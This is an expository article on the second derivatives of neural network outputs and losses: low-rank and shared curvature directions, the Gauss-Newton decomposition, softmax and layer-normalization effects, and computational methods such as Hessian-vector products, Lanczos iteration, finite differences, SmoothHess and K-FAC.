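# Low-dimensional structure in the second derivatives of neural networks

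## What the second derivatives of a network's outputs describe

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Each returned number is an output component. In a classifier, the output components are usually logits, which are raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. A language model returns one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary.

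The first derivatives of an output component describe how fast it rises or falls as each input number changes. The second derivatives describe how those rates change, or how the function bends. Each output component has its own matrix of second derivatives. For a realistic network these matrices are very large, but their structure is often much simpler than their size suggests. A few directions can account for most of the bending, and several outputs may bend along the same directions or along directions that fall into groups. Researchers use this structure to interpret networks, to guarantee that small changes to an image cannot alter its classification, and to recover a network's hidden weights from its outputs.

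### From slopes to curvature

A network with d inputs and K outputs computes a function z(x) = (z₁(x), …, z_K(x)). Its Jacobian J is the K × d matrix of first derivatives, with entries Jₖᵢ = ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ. The Hessian of output k, Hₖ, is the d × d matrix of second derivatives ∂²zₖ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. It is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function. Stacking the K Hessians gives the second-derivative tensor, which has K × d × d entries.

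*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) defines the Hessian for a single scalar quantity. The phrase "the Hessian of a network" is therefore incomplete unless one specifies which scalar is differentiated and with respect to which variables.

The second-order Taylor expansion puts slope and curvature together. For a small change δ to the input,

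zₖ(x + δ) ≈ zₖ(x) + Σᵢ Jₖᵢ δᵢ + ½ δᵀHₖδ

The middle term is the straight-line prediction, and the last term corrects it for curvature. Diagonal entries of Hₖ measure curvature along a single input, while off-diagonal entries measure the interaction between two inputs. For z = x₁x₂, the diagonal entries are zero and the off-diagonal entries are 1, because the output is linear in each input alone but its slope with respect to each input depends on the other.

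The ratio vᵀHₖv / vᵀv, which Grosse introduces as the Rayleigh quotient in *Taylor Approximations*, measures the bending along any direction v. The function curves upwards along v if the ratio is positive and downwards if it is negative. An eigenvector of Hₖ is a direction that the matrix stretches or flips without turning, so that Hₖv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric d × d matrix has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and in coordinates along them the interactions disappear. These eigenvectors are the curvature directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the strength of bending along it.

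The function z = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² has three first derivatives, each equal to 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). Every second derivative is therefore 2, and the Hessian is a 3 × 3 matrix filled with 2s. Multiplying it by (1,1,1) gives (6,6,6), so (1,1,1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 6. Multiplying it by (1,−1,0) or (1,1,−2) gives zero, because z depends only on the sum of the inputs and these directions leave the sum unchanged. One direction and one eigenvalue thus determine all nine entries. Where the sum is zero, all three first derivatives are zero, so the direction (1,1,1) can be recovered from the Hessian but not from the Jacobian.

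That matrix has rank one because it equals 2uuᵀ, where u is the column vector (1,1,1). Matrices from real networks seldom have such exact low rank. If the eigenvalues were 6, 0.1 and 0.05, the exact rank would be three, but keeping only the first direction would reproduce the matrix to within 2 percent, with error measured as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Effective rank is the number of directions needed to reach a stated accuracy, and it means little without that accuracy. The stable rank is a common alternative that needs no threshold. It is the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by the largest squared eigenvalue, which in this example is barely above 1.

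### Why outputs share directions

The simplest network with interesting curvature has one hidden layer:

zₖ(x) = Σⱼ vₖⱼ φ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + cₖ

Hidden unit j multiplies the input by its weight vector wⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ, and passes the result (its pre-activation) through a fixed curve φ, the activation function. Output k then adds up the units with its own weights vₖⱼ. Differentiating once with respect to x brings out a factor wⱼ by the chain rule, so the gradient of zₖ is Σⱼ vₖⱼ φ′(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) wⱼ. Differentiating again brings out a second one:

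Hₖ(x) = Σⱼ vₖⱼ φ″(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ

*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) derives this formula for the feed-forward part of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) had earlier given the equivalent expression for the difference between two logits of an image classifier. The function (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² is the smallest case, with a single hidden unit, w = (1,1,1) and φ(t) = t².

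The index k appears only in the output weight vₖⱼ, so the factors wⱼwⱼᵀ and the values φ″(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) are the same for every output. The Hessians of a thousand outputs at one point are therefore sums of the same rank-one factors with different coefficients. A projected Hessian, meaning the Hessian of a weighted sum of outputs such as "cat logit minus dog logit", is another such sum. Moving to another x changes the coefficients but not the factors. This makes a joint factorization possible, in which several Hessians are written in terms of one common set of factors. Hasan and Vassilev use it to recover the hidden directions.

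Two outputs' Hessians can share factors without sharing eigenvectors. Let a network have two inputs and two hidden units with w₁ = (1,0) and w₂ = (1,1), and suppose φ″ equals 1 for both units at some point. An output with weights 1 and 1 has a Hessian with rows (2,1) and (1,1), whose main eigenvector is close to (1, 0.62). An output with weights 1 and −1 has a Hessian with rows (0,−1) and (−1,−1), whose main eigenvector is close to (1, 1.62). The two Hessians have no eigenvector in common, and none of their eigenvectors is w₁ or w₂. Because a Hessian's eigenvectors are always perpendicular and hidden weight vectors usually are not, decomposing one output's Hessian by itself generally gives mixtures of the hidden directions.

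The formula limits the rank to the number of hidden units that have both a nonzero output weight and a nonzero φ″, so the rank is low when there are fewer such units than inputs. This limit does not usually guarantee low rank in transformers, because their feed-forward layers have more hidden units than inputs; the ones that Hasan and Vassilev studied have 64 inputs and 128 hidden units. Low effective rank can still arise if the weight vectors lie close to a plane or other low-dimensional subspace, if an output depends on only a few units, or if most units operate where φ is nearly linear.

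The shape of φ makes the last of these plausible. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, work out the second derivative of GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers. It is about 0.8 at zero and shrinks quickly on both sides. At 3 its magnitude is about 0.03, so a unit with pre-activation 3 adds roughly 1/25 of the curvature it would add at 0. A unit where φ″ is exactly zero contributes nothing to any output's Hessian at that point, however strongly it affects the outputs' values. The rank at one point may therefore understate the number of directions the network uses elsewhere.

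ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, is the extreme case. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, so φ″ is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network therefore has zero input curvature at almost every point, and its slope changes only at the boundaries between linear regions.

For deeper networks that stack layers with smooth activation functions, Singla and Feizi prove that the Hessian of an output is still a sum of rank-one terms, one for each hidden unit in every layer. Each term's direction is the gradient of the unit's pre-activation with respect to the input, and its coefficient is φ″ at that unit times the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's activation. At a given input x, all outputs still share the same directions. In the first layer these are the weight vectors, but from the second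 layer on they depend on x, so two inputs may have different directions as well as different coefficients.

Hasan and Vassilev's proof also covers convolutional layers, but transformers contain other sources of curvature. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, contributes none because adding x is linear. They show that layer normalization, which rescales a vector before it enters the next layer, adds a separate curvature term, and they avoid that term by taking the already normalized vector as x.

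Singla and Feizi used the formula to compute a distance within which no change to an image can alter the predicted class. In the one-hidden-layer case, only φ″ depends on the input, and for smooth activations such as tanh it stays between fixed limits. They could therefore bound the eigenvalues for all inputs at once and calculate the distance from those bounds.

### Inputs, activations and parameters

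So far x has been the network's input, but one can also differentiate the same output with respect to other variables, which changes what a "direction" means.

A direction in input space is a pattern of change to the data. For an image, it is a faint picture added to the original. A direction in activation space, the space of internal vectors at a chosen layer, is a change to what one part of the network passes to the next. Hasan and Vassilev's x is an activation vector, so the directions they recover are not pictures or phrases, and interpreting them in terms of images takes further work. A direction in parameter space is a coordinated change to the weights and, unlike the other two, alters how the network treats every input.

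Grosse gives an example of such directions in a small linear network that he trained to compress 20 numbers into 10 and then reconstruct them, with a mild penalty on the weights. He measured the curvature of the training objective at its optimum along two directions in parameter space, neither of which corresponds to a single weight. The curvature was 1.36 along the direction that enlarges all the weights together and 0.0004 along the direction that rotates two of the ten internal coordinates. The second value is so much smaller because the rotation changes only the penalty and leaves the reconstruction intact.

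The one-hidden-layer network also has a formula in parameter space, similar to the first but with the input in place of the weight vector. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives the second derivative of the output with respect to a single hidden weight as the product of the unit's output weight, φ″, and the square of the input component that the weight multiplies. For all the weights of hidden unit j together, this becomes the block vₖⱼ φ″(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) xxᵀ. Second derivatives that mix the parameters of two different hidden units are zero, so the parameter Hessian of the output splits into one block per unit, as *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) sets out.

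Each block also contains the mixed derivative between an output weight vₖⱼ and the hidden weights wⱼ, which is φ′(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) x. Because this term depends on φ′ rather than φ″, it does not generally vanish in a ReLU network. Bakker, Henry and Hodas (2018), in *The Outer Product Structure of Neural Network Derivatives*, found the same pattern in ReLU networks of any depth, where second derivatives between weights in the same layer vanish but those between weights in different layers generally do not. A network can therefore have zero curvature in its inputs and substantial curvature in its parameters at the same point.

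The contrast is starker in a network without activation functions. If z = θ₂θ₁x, with two weights and one input, then z is linear in x, but its parameter Hessian has x in both off-diagonal entries and eigenvalues x and −x. For deep linear networks with many weights, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) proved in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* that the rank of the training loss's parameter Hessian depends on the sum of the hidden layers' widths, whereas the number of parameters grows with the sum of their squares.

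Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026) warn in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* that, in networks with more complicated wiring, using ReLU doesn't guarantee zero input curvature if the network also multiplies activations together or normalizes them.

### Curvature of the outputs and curvature of the loss

Most published work on Hessians of neural networks concerns the loss rather than the outputs. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and training is meant to reduce it. It can be strongly curved even when none of the outputs is curved.

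Let θ stand for the parameters, y for the correct answer and L(θ) = ℓ(z(θ), y) for the loss on one example. By the chain rule, the slope of L with respect to a parameter θₐ is the sum over outputs of (∂ℓ/∂zₖ)(∂zₖ/∂θₐ). Each summand is a product, and both of its factors change as the parameters move. Differentiating the first factor and then the second gives two terms:

∇²L = JᵀH_ℓJ + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ

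Here J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the parameters, ∇²zₖ is the parameter Hessian of output k, and H_ℓ is the K × K Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. For a whole dataset, one averages over the examples. The first term is the Gauss-Newton term and the second is the output-curvature term. Singh and colleagues call them the "outer-product Hessian" and the "functional Hessian", and Dauphin and colleagues call the second one the "Nonlinear Modeling Error matrix".

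The Gauss-Newton term depends on the network only through its outputs and their first derivatives. The only second derivatives in the term are those in H_ℓ, which come from the loss function the designer chose. For squared error, H_ℓ is the identity matrix. For softmax cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, it is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. Replacing the network with its linear approximation and then taking the Hessian of the loss gives the same Gauss-Newton matrix.

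The output-curvature term is a projected Hessian whose weights are the prediction errors. These are z − y for squared error and p − y for cross-entropy, where y is 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

Two toy functions of three inputs illustrate the difference, since the same algebra holds for derivatives with respect to inputs. The first is the sum z = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, with the loss ½(z − 1)². The output is linear, so its Hessian is zero, but the Gauss-Newton term is a matrix of 1s with eigenvalue 3 along (1,1,1). Someone who saw only that matrix might conclude that the function bends in that direction. The second function is the square of the sum, z = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)², with the same loss. Where the inputs add up to 0, the Jacobian is zero and so is the Gauss-Newton term, and all the curvature of the loss, −6 along (1,1,1), comes from the curvature of the output. Where they add up to 1,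 the prediction is exact, so the output-curvature term is zero and the Gauss-Newton term has eigenvalue 12 along (1,1,1).

The two terms also have low rank for different reasons. On one example, the rank of the Gauss-Newton term is at most the number of outputs, because J has only that many rows, and softmax lowers this limit by one. For a ten-class classifier, the rank is therefore at most nine per example, whatever the activation function or number of parameters. This is partly why parameter curvature so often lines up with classes.

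Dropping the output-curvature term is an old approximation. For squared error, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) bounds the approximation error by the largest curvature of any output times the sum of the absolute prediction errors, so the approximation improves as the fit does. Grosse points out that making the term vanish this way requires the network to minimize the loss on every training example separately, and a network too small to do so will have a nonzero approximation error even at its best parameters. The term can also vanish because the prediction errors cancel on average. Dauphin and colleagues show that it averages to exactly zero if one draws the labels from the model's own predicted probabilities. The Fisher information matrix, which one can define as an average of loss Hessians under such labels, therefore equals the Gauss-Newton term and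 contains no output curvature.

Methods called "second-order" often leave out the second derivatives of the network's outputs. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, apply the term to popular optimizers such as Shampoo and SOAP, though these approximate at most the Gauss-Newton term, which in their words "drops the curvature of the model". K-FAC, which approximates a layer's curvature by the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, usually starts from the same term. The omission does not seem to hurt training. Using the full Gauss-Newton matrix on language models of up to 150 million parameters, Abreu and colleagues reached a target loss in 54 steps where SOAP took 292, although each of their steps took far more computation. Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026), in *Error whitening*, report that Gauss-Newton updates even beat Newton's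 method, which uses both terms, on a range of smaller problems. These results show which matrix makes a good training step, but they do not show how much the outputs bend, or along which directions.

Dauphin and colleagues found a case where the neglected term does matter. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, which brings the full loss Hessian into each update. Without the penalty, ReLU and GELU networks reached the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.8 percent. As the penalty grew, the GELU networks improved and the ReLU networks got worse. The two activation functions have nearly the same values but very different second derivatives, so the researchers left the values alone and changed only the second derivative that the software returned, giving ReLU an artificial one and setting GELU's to zero. The penalty then helped the ReLU networks and stopped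 helping the GELU networks.

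## Choosing what to differentiate and computing the curvature

Before computing a Hessian, a researcher has to choose whether to differentiate a logit or the loss, which variables to differentiate with respect to, and whether to work at a single point or average over data. Each choice can add curvature that has little to do with the part of the network under study.

### Logits, probabilities and loss

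Softmax is a curved function, so any quantity computed after it has curvature even where the logits are linear. The log-probability of class k is its logit minus log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating twice with respect to the input gives

∇² log pₖ = Hₖ − Σⱼ pⱼHⱼ − Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The first two terms form a projected Hessian, which is the curvature of logit k minus the probability-weighted average curvature of all the logits. The last term contains only first derivatives of the network and is the same for every class. The log-probabilities of different classes therefore share curvature directions even when the logits have no curvature.

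Curvature measured after softmax depends on the classifier's confidence as well as on the network's own curvature. With two classes and logits x and 0, for example, the second derivative of log p₁ with respect to x is −p₁(1 − p₁). That is −0.25 at x = 0 and about −0.0025 at x = 6, where the classifier is nearly certain. In a ReLU network, softmax is the only source of input curvature. As Torop, Masoomi and colleagues point out in *SmoothHess* (2023), such a network's probabilities and cross-entropy loss have usable second derivatives, but its logits and internal units do not.

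Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is why Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, count nine effective outputs for a ten-class classifier. Raw logits can therefore share curvature that never affects a prediction. Taking the difference between two logits, or subtracting the mean of all the logits from one of them, removes this shared curvature.

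Transforming the loss can change more than the scale of its Hessian. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (Ilin, 2025) differentiates perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average loss L per token. The Hessian of perplexity is exp(L)(∇²L + ∇L∇Lᵀ). The rank-one term ∇L∇Lᵀ points along the gradient and is zero only where the gradient is zero.

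### Inputs, layers and normalization

The size of the Hessian depends on which variables we differentiate with respect to. Kühn and Rosenow trained a classifier on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and 410,880 parameters. In double precision, at 8 bytes per number, the Hessian of one logit takes 131 kilobytes with respect to a hidden layer, 75 megabytes with respect to the input, and 410,880² × 8 bytes, or about 1.35 terabytes, with respect to the parameters.

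In a transformer, one must also choose whether to differentiate before or after layer normalization. Leaving out its learned scale and shift, layer normalization maps a vector x with d entries to √d x̃/‖x̃‖, where x̃ is x minus its mean. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) gives its Jacobian as

J_LN = (√d/‖x̃‖) (I − x̃x̃ᵀ/‖x̃‖²) (I − 11ᵀ/d)

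The right-hand bracket removes any change that shifts all the entries equally, and the left-hand one removes any change to the length of x̃. For a quantity q that depends on x only through z = LN(x), Hasan and Vassilev use the chain rule to write the Hessian before normalization as

∇²ₓq = J_LNᵀ (∇²_z q) J_LN + Σᵣ (∂q/∂zᵣ) ∇²ₓLNᵣ

The second term is the curvature of the normalization itself, and it remains even if q is linear in z. This is the case for the logits of many language models, which end by normalizing a vector and multiplying it by a matrix. The logits have no curvature with respect to the normalized vector, but they have a lot of curvature with respect to the vector before normalization.

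This added curvature is largest for short vectors. Multiplying x by a constant leaves LN(x) unchanged, so doubling x halves the first derivatives of q and quarters the second derivatives. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) proves upper bounds on both that grow as the spread of the entries of x shrinks. Scale invariance also makes the Hessian of q multiplied by x equal to minus the gradient of q, so a Hessian taken before normalization always contains some first-derivative information. Differentiating after normalization avoids this, but it may return directions in which the normalized vector cannot move, since that vector always has mean zero and length √d.

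### One point or an average

All examples share the same parameters, so averaging a parameter Hessian over a dataset is natural. Input and activation Hessians are evaluated at a different point for each example. If an output has curvature +1 along some direction for half the examples and −1 for the rest, the average is zero even though the output curves at every example. Averaging the squares prevents this cancellation but loses the sign. Torop and colleagues keep the sign and work near a single input.

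An average over too few examples can also have low rank just because the sample is small. For a ten-class classifier, each example adds at most nine to the rank of the Gauss-Newton term, so the average over 100 examples has rank at most 900.

Estimating the average curvature of the loss seems to take little data. Ilin computed a 25 × 25 piece of the perplexity Hessian of OPT-125M, a small language model, and found that about 60 text samples gave nearly the same matrix as all 140. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) increased the amount of data 30-fold for the language model Pythia-160M and saw no meaningful change in the distribution of eigenvalues. Neither test compared eigenvectors, which can keep changing with more data after the eigenvalues have stabilized.

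### Why ReLU removes some curvature and keeps the rest

As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, a ReLU network with two hidden layers computes

z = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. This is linear in x, so the input Hessian of every logit is zero except at the boundaries where a unit switches.

The output is also linear in each weight matrix separately, but it involves products of the matrices. This explains why Bakker and colleagues found that the blocks of the parameter Hessian connecting different layers are nonzero, while those within a layer are zero.

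In *Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures*, Dangel, Harmeling and Hennig (2020) pass second derivatives of the loss backwards through the network one operation at a time. At each operation, the chain rule gives two terms, as it does for the whole loss. One carries back the curvature of everything that comes later, and the other comes from the operation's own second derivatives. For an activation function, this second term is a diagonal matrix whose entries are φ″ times the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output, so it vanishes for ReLU. Within each layer, the loss Hessian of a ReLU network therefore equals its Gauss-Newton term. All of the output-curvature term lies in the blocks between layers, so a method that treats each layer separately discards it.

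### Smoothing a ReLU network

Averaging the input Hessian of a ReLU network over nearby points gives zero, because the Hessian is zero at each of them. Torop and colleagues instead average the function and then differentiate. They add Gaussian noise δ with covariance Σ to the input x and define h(x) as the average of f(x + δ), where f is a logit, an internal unit or a probability. The function h is smooth, and they call its Hessian SmoothHess.

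Computing it does not require any second derivatives of f. Stein's lemma is an identity that turns an average of derivatives under Gaussian noise into an average of values multiplied by the noise. The usual second-order version requires a continuous gradient, which ReLU networks lack. Torop and colleagues proved that the relevant half of the identity still yields the Hessian of h:

∇²h(x) = E[Σ⁻¹ δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ]

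A single ReLU at its corner shows why this works. With noise δ of standard deviation σ, the slope is 1 when δ is positive and 0 otherwise. The average of δ times the slope is σ/√(2π), and dividing by σ² gives 0.40/σ. Averaging the second derivatives at the sampled points would give zero, because the ReLU bends only at its corner and samples almost never land there.

To estimate the matrix, one draws n noise vectors, computes the gradient at each noisy input, multiplies each noise vector by its gradient to form a d × d matrix, applies Σ⁻¹ and averages. The result is not exactly symmetric for finite n, so one then averages it with its transpose. This takes n gradient evaluations plus on the order of nd² operations for the products. Torop and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for a given error grows roughly in proportion to d. The estimate has rank at most 2n, so its low rank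 is not evidence that the true matrix has low rank when n is smaller than d/2.

The noise level sets the size of the neighbourhood. When the dimension d is large, a Gaussian vector with standard deviation σ almost always has length close to σ√d, so σ = r/√d samples a shell of radius r around the input. A common alternative replaces each of the network's ReLUs with SoftPlus, a rounded version, but it is hard to predict how this smooths the final output. On a toy function whose interaction strength was 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants of a plane, SmoothHess evaluated at the centre gave roughly their average, 2.5, at all but the smallest noise levels. SoftPlus gave that value only over a narrow range of settings.

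Torop and colleagues also tested how well the estimated slope and curvature predict a network's outputs at nearby points. SmoothHess combined with the averaged gradient had the lowest error in all 18 comparisons on three image datasets. For a CIFAR-10 logit within a radius of 0.25, its mean squared error was 0.00098, against 0.0021 for SoftPlus and 0.013 for the averaged gradient alone. The main limit is the size of the matrix, which has around 10¹⁰ entries for ImageNet photographs. Torop and colleagues suggest estimating only its leading eigenvectors in such cases.

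### Automatic differentiation and Hessian-vector products

Automatic differentiation can compute the second derivatives of smooth networks exactly, up to rounding, by applying the chain rule to each operation in a program. Forward mode follows one direction of change from the inputs to the outputs. Reverse mode, the usual way to compute a gradient, starts from one scalar output and returns its derivatives with respect to all inputs in a single backward pass. Differentiating each of the gradient's d entries gives the full Hessian and takes about d further passes for each output.

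The order of the two modes affects time and memory use in practice. *Sound Matching an Analogue Levelling Amplifier Using the Newton-Raphson Method* (2025) reports that computing full Hessians for one small model in PyTorch took 26 to 65 milliseconds and 1.1 to 6.3 gigabytes of memory, depending on the order and the implementation. Applying reverse mode twice was the most efficient.

Most large-scale work avoids the full matrix by using Hessian-vector products. Barak Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to compute Hv exactly without forming H:

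1. Compute the gradient g of the chosen scalar and keep the record of operations that produced it.
2. Take the dot product g·v, treating v as constant.
3. Differentiate this single number. The result is Hv.

The gradient of z = x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁). Its dot product with v = (1,0) is x₂, and the gradient of x₂ is (0,1), the first column of the Hessian.

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) estimates that a Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as 12 evaluations of the function, regardless of the number of variables. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, count nine matrix multiplications per linear layer, compared with three for a gradient. The product also requires memory to store the intermediate values that the backward passes need. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) recommends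 taking the forward-mode derivative of a reverse-mode gradient, because this avoids storing the values from the inner backward pass.

One product gives little information about H, so the choice of vectors matters. Ilin uses vectors of random +1s and −1s. Multiplying v by Hv entry by entry and averaging over many such vectors gives the diagonal of H, because the contributions of the off-diagonal entries cancel on average. This works for all 589,824 parameters of one attention matrix in OPT-125M, whose full Hessian would have about 350 billion entries. However, the diagonal doesn't show which directions a function bends along. The function (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² bends along only one direction, but its Hessian has the diagonal (2,2,2), the same as that of a function with Hessian 2I, which bends equally in all directions.

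### Lanczos iteration

Lanczos iteration uses Hessian-vector products to find the directions of strongest curvature. It starts from a random unit vector q₁. At step j it does the following:

1. Compute z = Hqⱼ and record αⱼ = qⱼ·z.
2. Subtract from z its components along qⱼ and the previous vector.
3. Record the length of what remains as βⱼ, and divide by it to get the next vector.

After m steps, the numbers α form the diagonal of a small m × m matrix T, and the numbers β form the diagonals on either side of it. The eigenvalues of T, called Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of H. Combining the vectors q with the eigenvectors of T gives approximate eigenvectors of H.

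For the 3 × 3 matrix filled with 2s, starting from (1,0,0), the first product is (2,2,2). This gives α₁ = 2, β₁ = 2√2 and the second vector (0,1,1)/√2, which gives α₂ = 4. The remainder is then zero, so the iteration stops. T has rows (2, 2√2) and (2√2, 4), with eigenvalues 6 and 0. The original matrix has eigenvalues 6, 0 and 0, so Lanczos found only one of the two zeros. In exact arithmetic, Lanczos with one starting vector can find only one direction for each distinct eigenvalue.

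Squaring the first entry of each eigenvector of T gives a weight for its eigenvalue, here 1/3 for 6 and 2/3 for 0. These weights are the true proportions, since one of the three eigenvalues is 6 and the other two are 0. With a random starting vector, the weights are correct on average, so averaging over several starts estimates the whole distribution of eigenvalues. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) explained this method, called stochastic Lanczos quadrature, for a machine-learning audience.

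Lanczos resolves large, well-separated eigenvalues first and is inaccurate near zero, where most eigenvalues of a loss Hessian lie. A run of m steps returns at most m values to represent thousands or millions of eigenvalues. *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network* (2023) warns that Lanczos doesn't compute zero eigenvalues accurately, especially in short runs, and misses very small ones. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) estimates the share of zero eigenvalues from the weight of the Ritz value nearest zero. Longer runs can split that weight between several Ritz values, so for Hessians the paper adds the weights of the two nearest zero. Runs with far fewer steps than there are eigenvalues can show how many large eigenvalues stand out, but not the exact rank or which directions are truly flat.

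The vectors q should stay perpendicular to each other, but rounding errors accumulate until the iteration finds the same direction again and produces "ghost" copies of its eigenvalue. A reader could mistake these copies for a group of separate directions. The standard remedy, which *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) uses, is to subtract the components along all earlier vectors at every step. This requires storing all the vectors, and for a model with a billion parameters, 100 vectors in single precision take 400 gigabytes. Storing them in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, halves the memory, and Granziol and Juarev found that it barely changed the spectrum of Pythia-160M.

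Kühn and Rosenow used a restarted version of Lanczos to compute the 5,000 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian of their CIFAR-10 network. Storing the corresponding eigenvectors takes 16 gigabytes, while the full Hessian would take 1.35 terabytes. They had to study the other 405,880 directions indirectly.

### Finite differences

Someone who can only run a network, without access to its derivatives, can estimate curvature from its outputs. For a small step h along input i,

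Hᵢᵢ ≈ [f(x + heᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − heᵢ)]/h²

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. A mixed entry uses the four points x ± heᵢ ± heⱼ, with plus signs for the two corners where the steps have the same sign, minus signs for the others, and a divisor of 4h². The full Hessian needs one evaluation at x, two for each diagonal entry and four for each pair of inputs, or 1 + 2d + 2d(d − 1) = 2d² + 1 in all. For the 64-dimensional activation vectors that Hasan and Vassilev studied, this is 8,193.

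Each evaluation returns the whole output vector, so the same 8,193 evaluations give the Hessian of every output and of every weighted sum of outputs. Automatic differentiation would need 64 Hessian-vector products for each output, which by the textbook estimate take about as much computation as 770 evaluations. By this rough count, finite differences need less computation when there are more than about ten outputs, though they are less accurate.

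The accuracy depends on h. In the Taylor expansions of f(x + heᵢ) and f(x − heᵢ), the odd powers of h cancel when the two are added. What remains after dividing by h² is the true second derivative plus h²/12 times the fourth derivative. If M bounds the fourth derivative, this truncation error is at most Mh²/12. Suppose each output also has an error of up to τ from rounding or added noise. The three values enter with weights 1, −2 and 1, so these errors contribute up to 4τ/h². Hence

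error ≤ Mh²/12 + 4τ/h²

A smaller step reduces the first term and increases the second. The bound is lowest when they are equal, at h = (48τ/M)^(1/4), where it is 2√(Mτ/3). For M = 1 this gives:

| Error in each output | Best step h | Error bound for the second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ (roughly double precision) | 0.00026 | 0.000000012 |
| 10⁻⁷ (roughly single precision) | 0.047 | 0.00037 |
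| 0.0005 (rounding to three decimals) | 0.39 | 0.026 |

With single precision and a step of 0.001, the noise term alone would be 0.4. Ilin saw this instability in practice and preferred automatic differentiation.

Finite differences can also give misleading values for ReLU networks, because the evaluation points may lie on both sides of a corner. For max(0, x) at x = 0.01 with h = 0.1, the formula returns 9, although the second derivative there is zero. Hasan and Vassilev note that such values come from a change in which units are active rather than from smooth curvature. Granziol and Juarev prove that, for smooth functions, a second difference equals a weighted average of the curvature between x − h and x + h, with the most weight at x. Finite differences therefore smooth the curvature, and h plays the same role as the noise level in SmoothHess.

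Where gradients are available, one can also take differences of gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)]/(2ε)

Approximating a Hessian-vector product by the difference between two gradients is less sensitive to rounding because it divides by ε rather than ε². It takes two gradient evaluations, doesn't require storing a record of how the first derivative was computed, and works when a model's parameters are spread over many machines. Granziol and Juarev needed 9.4 seconds per product for a 32-billion-parameter model on a machine with eight GPUs. On Pythia-160M, isolated large eigenvalues appeared for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix.

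They also applied ten Lanczos steps to OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model, with ε = 10⁻⁴. This result is less secure because the changes to the weights may have been too small for single precision. A unit vector in 120 billion dimensions has typical entries of about 0.000003, so multiplying by ε gives a change of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per weight. Single-precision numbers near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart. Rounding would therefore have erased most of the change to the weights unless the software rescaled v or held the weights in higher precision.

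### K-FAC

K-FAC replaces the curvature of each layer with a matrix simple enough to store and invert. Take a layer that multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the result. The gradient with respect to W is gaᵀ. Written as one long vector, it is the Kronecker product a ⊗ g, which contains every entry of a multiplied by every entry of g. If the labels come from the model's own predictions, the average product of this vector with itself is the layer's block of the Fisher matrix, which equals the Gauss-Newton term:

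E[(a ⊗ g)(a ⊗ g)ᵀ] = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ]

The K-FAC tutorial by Dangel and colleagues calls the next step the expectation approximation. It replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ]

For the first layer of Kühn and Rosenow's network, which has 393,216 weights, the exact block has 155 billion entries, while the two factors together have 9.5 million. The eigenvectors of the approximation are also easy to find, because each one combines an eigenvector of the input factor with an eigenvector of the gradient factor, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. Researchers have used these eigenvectors to separate memorization from general computation in language models.

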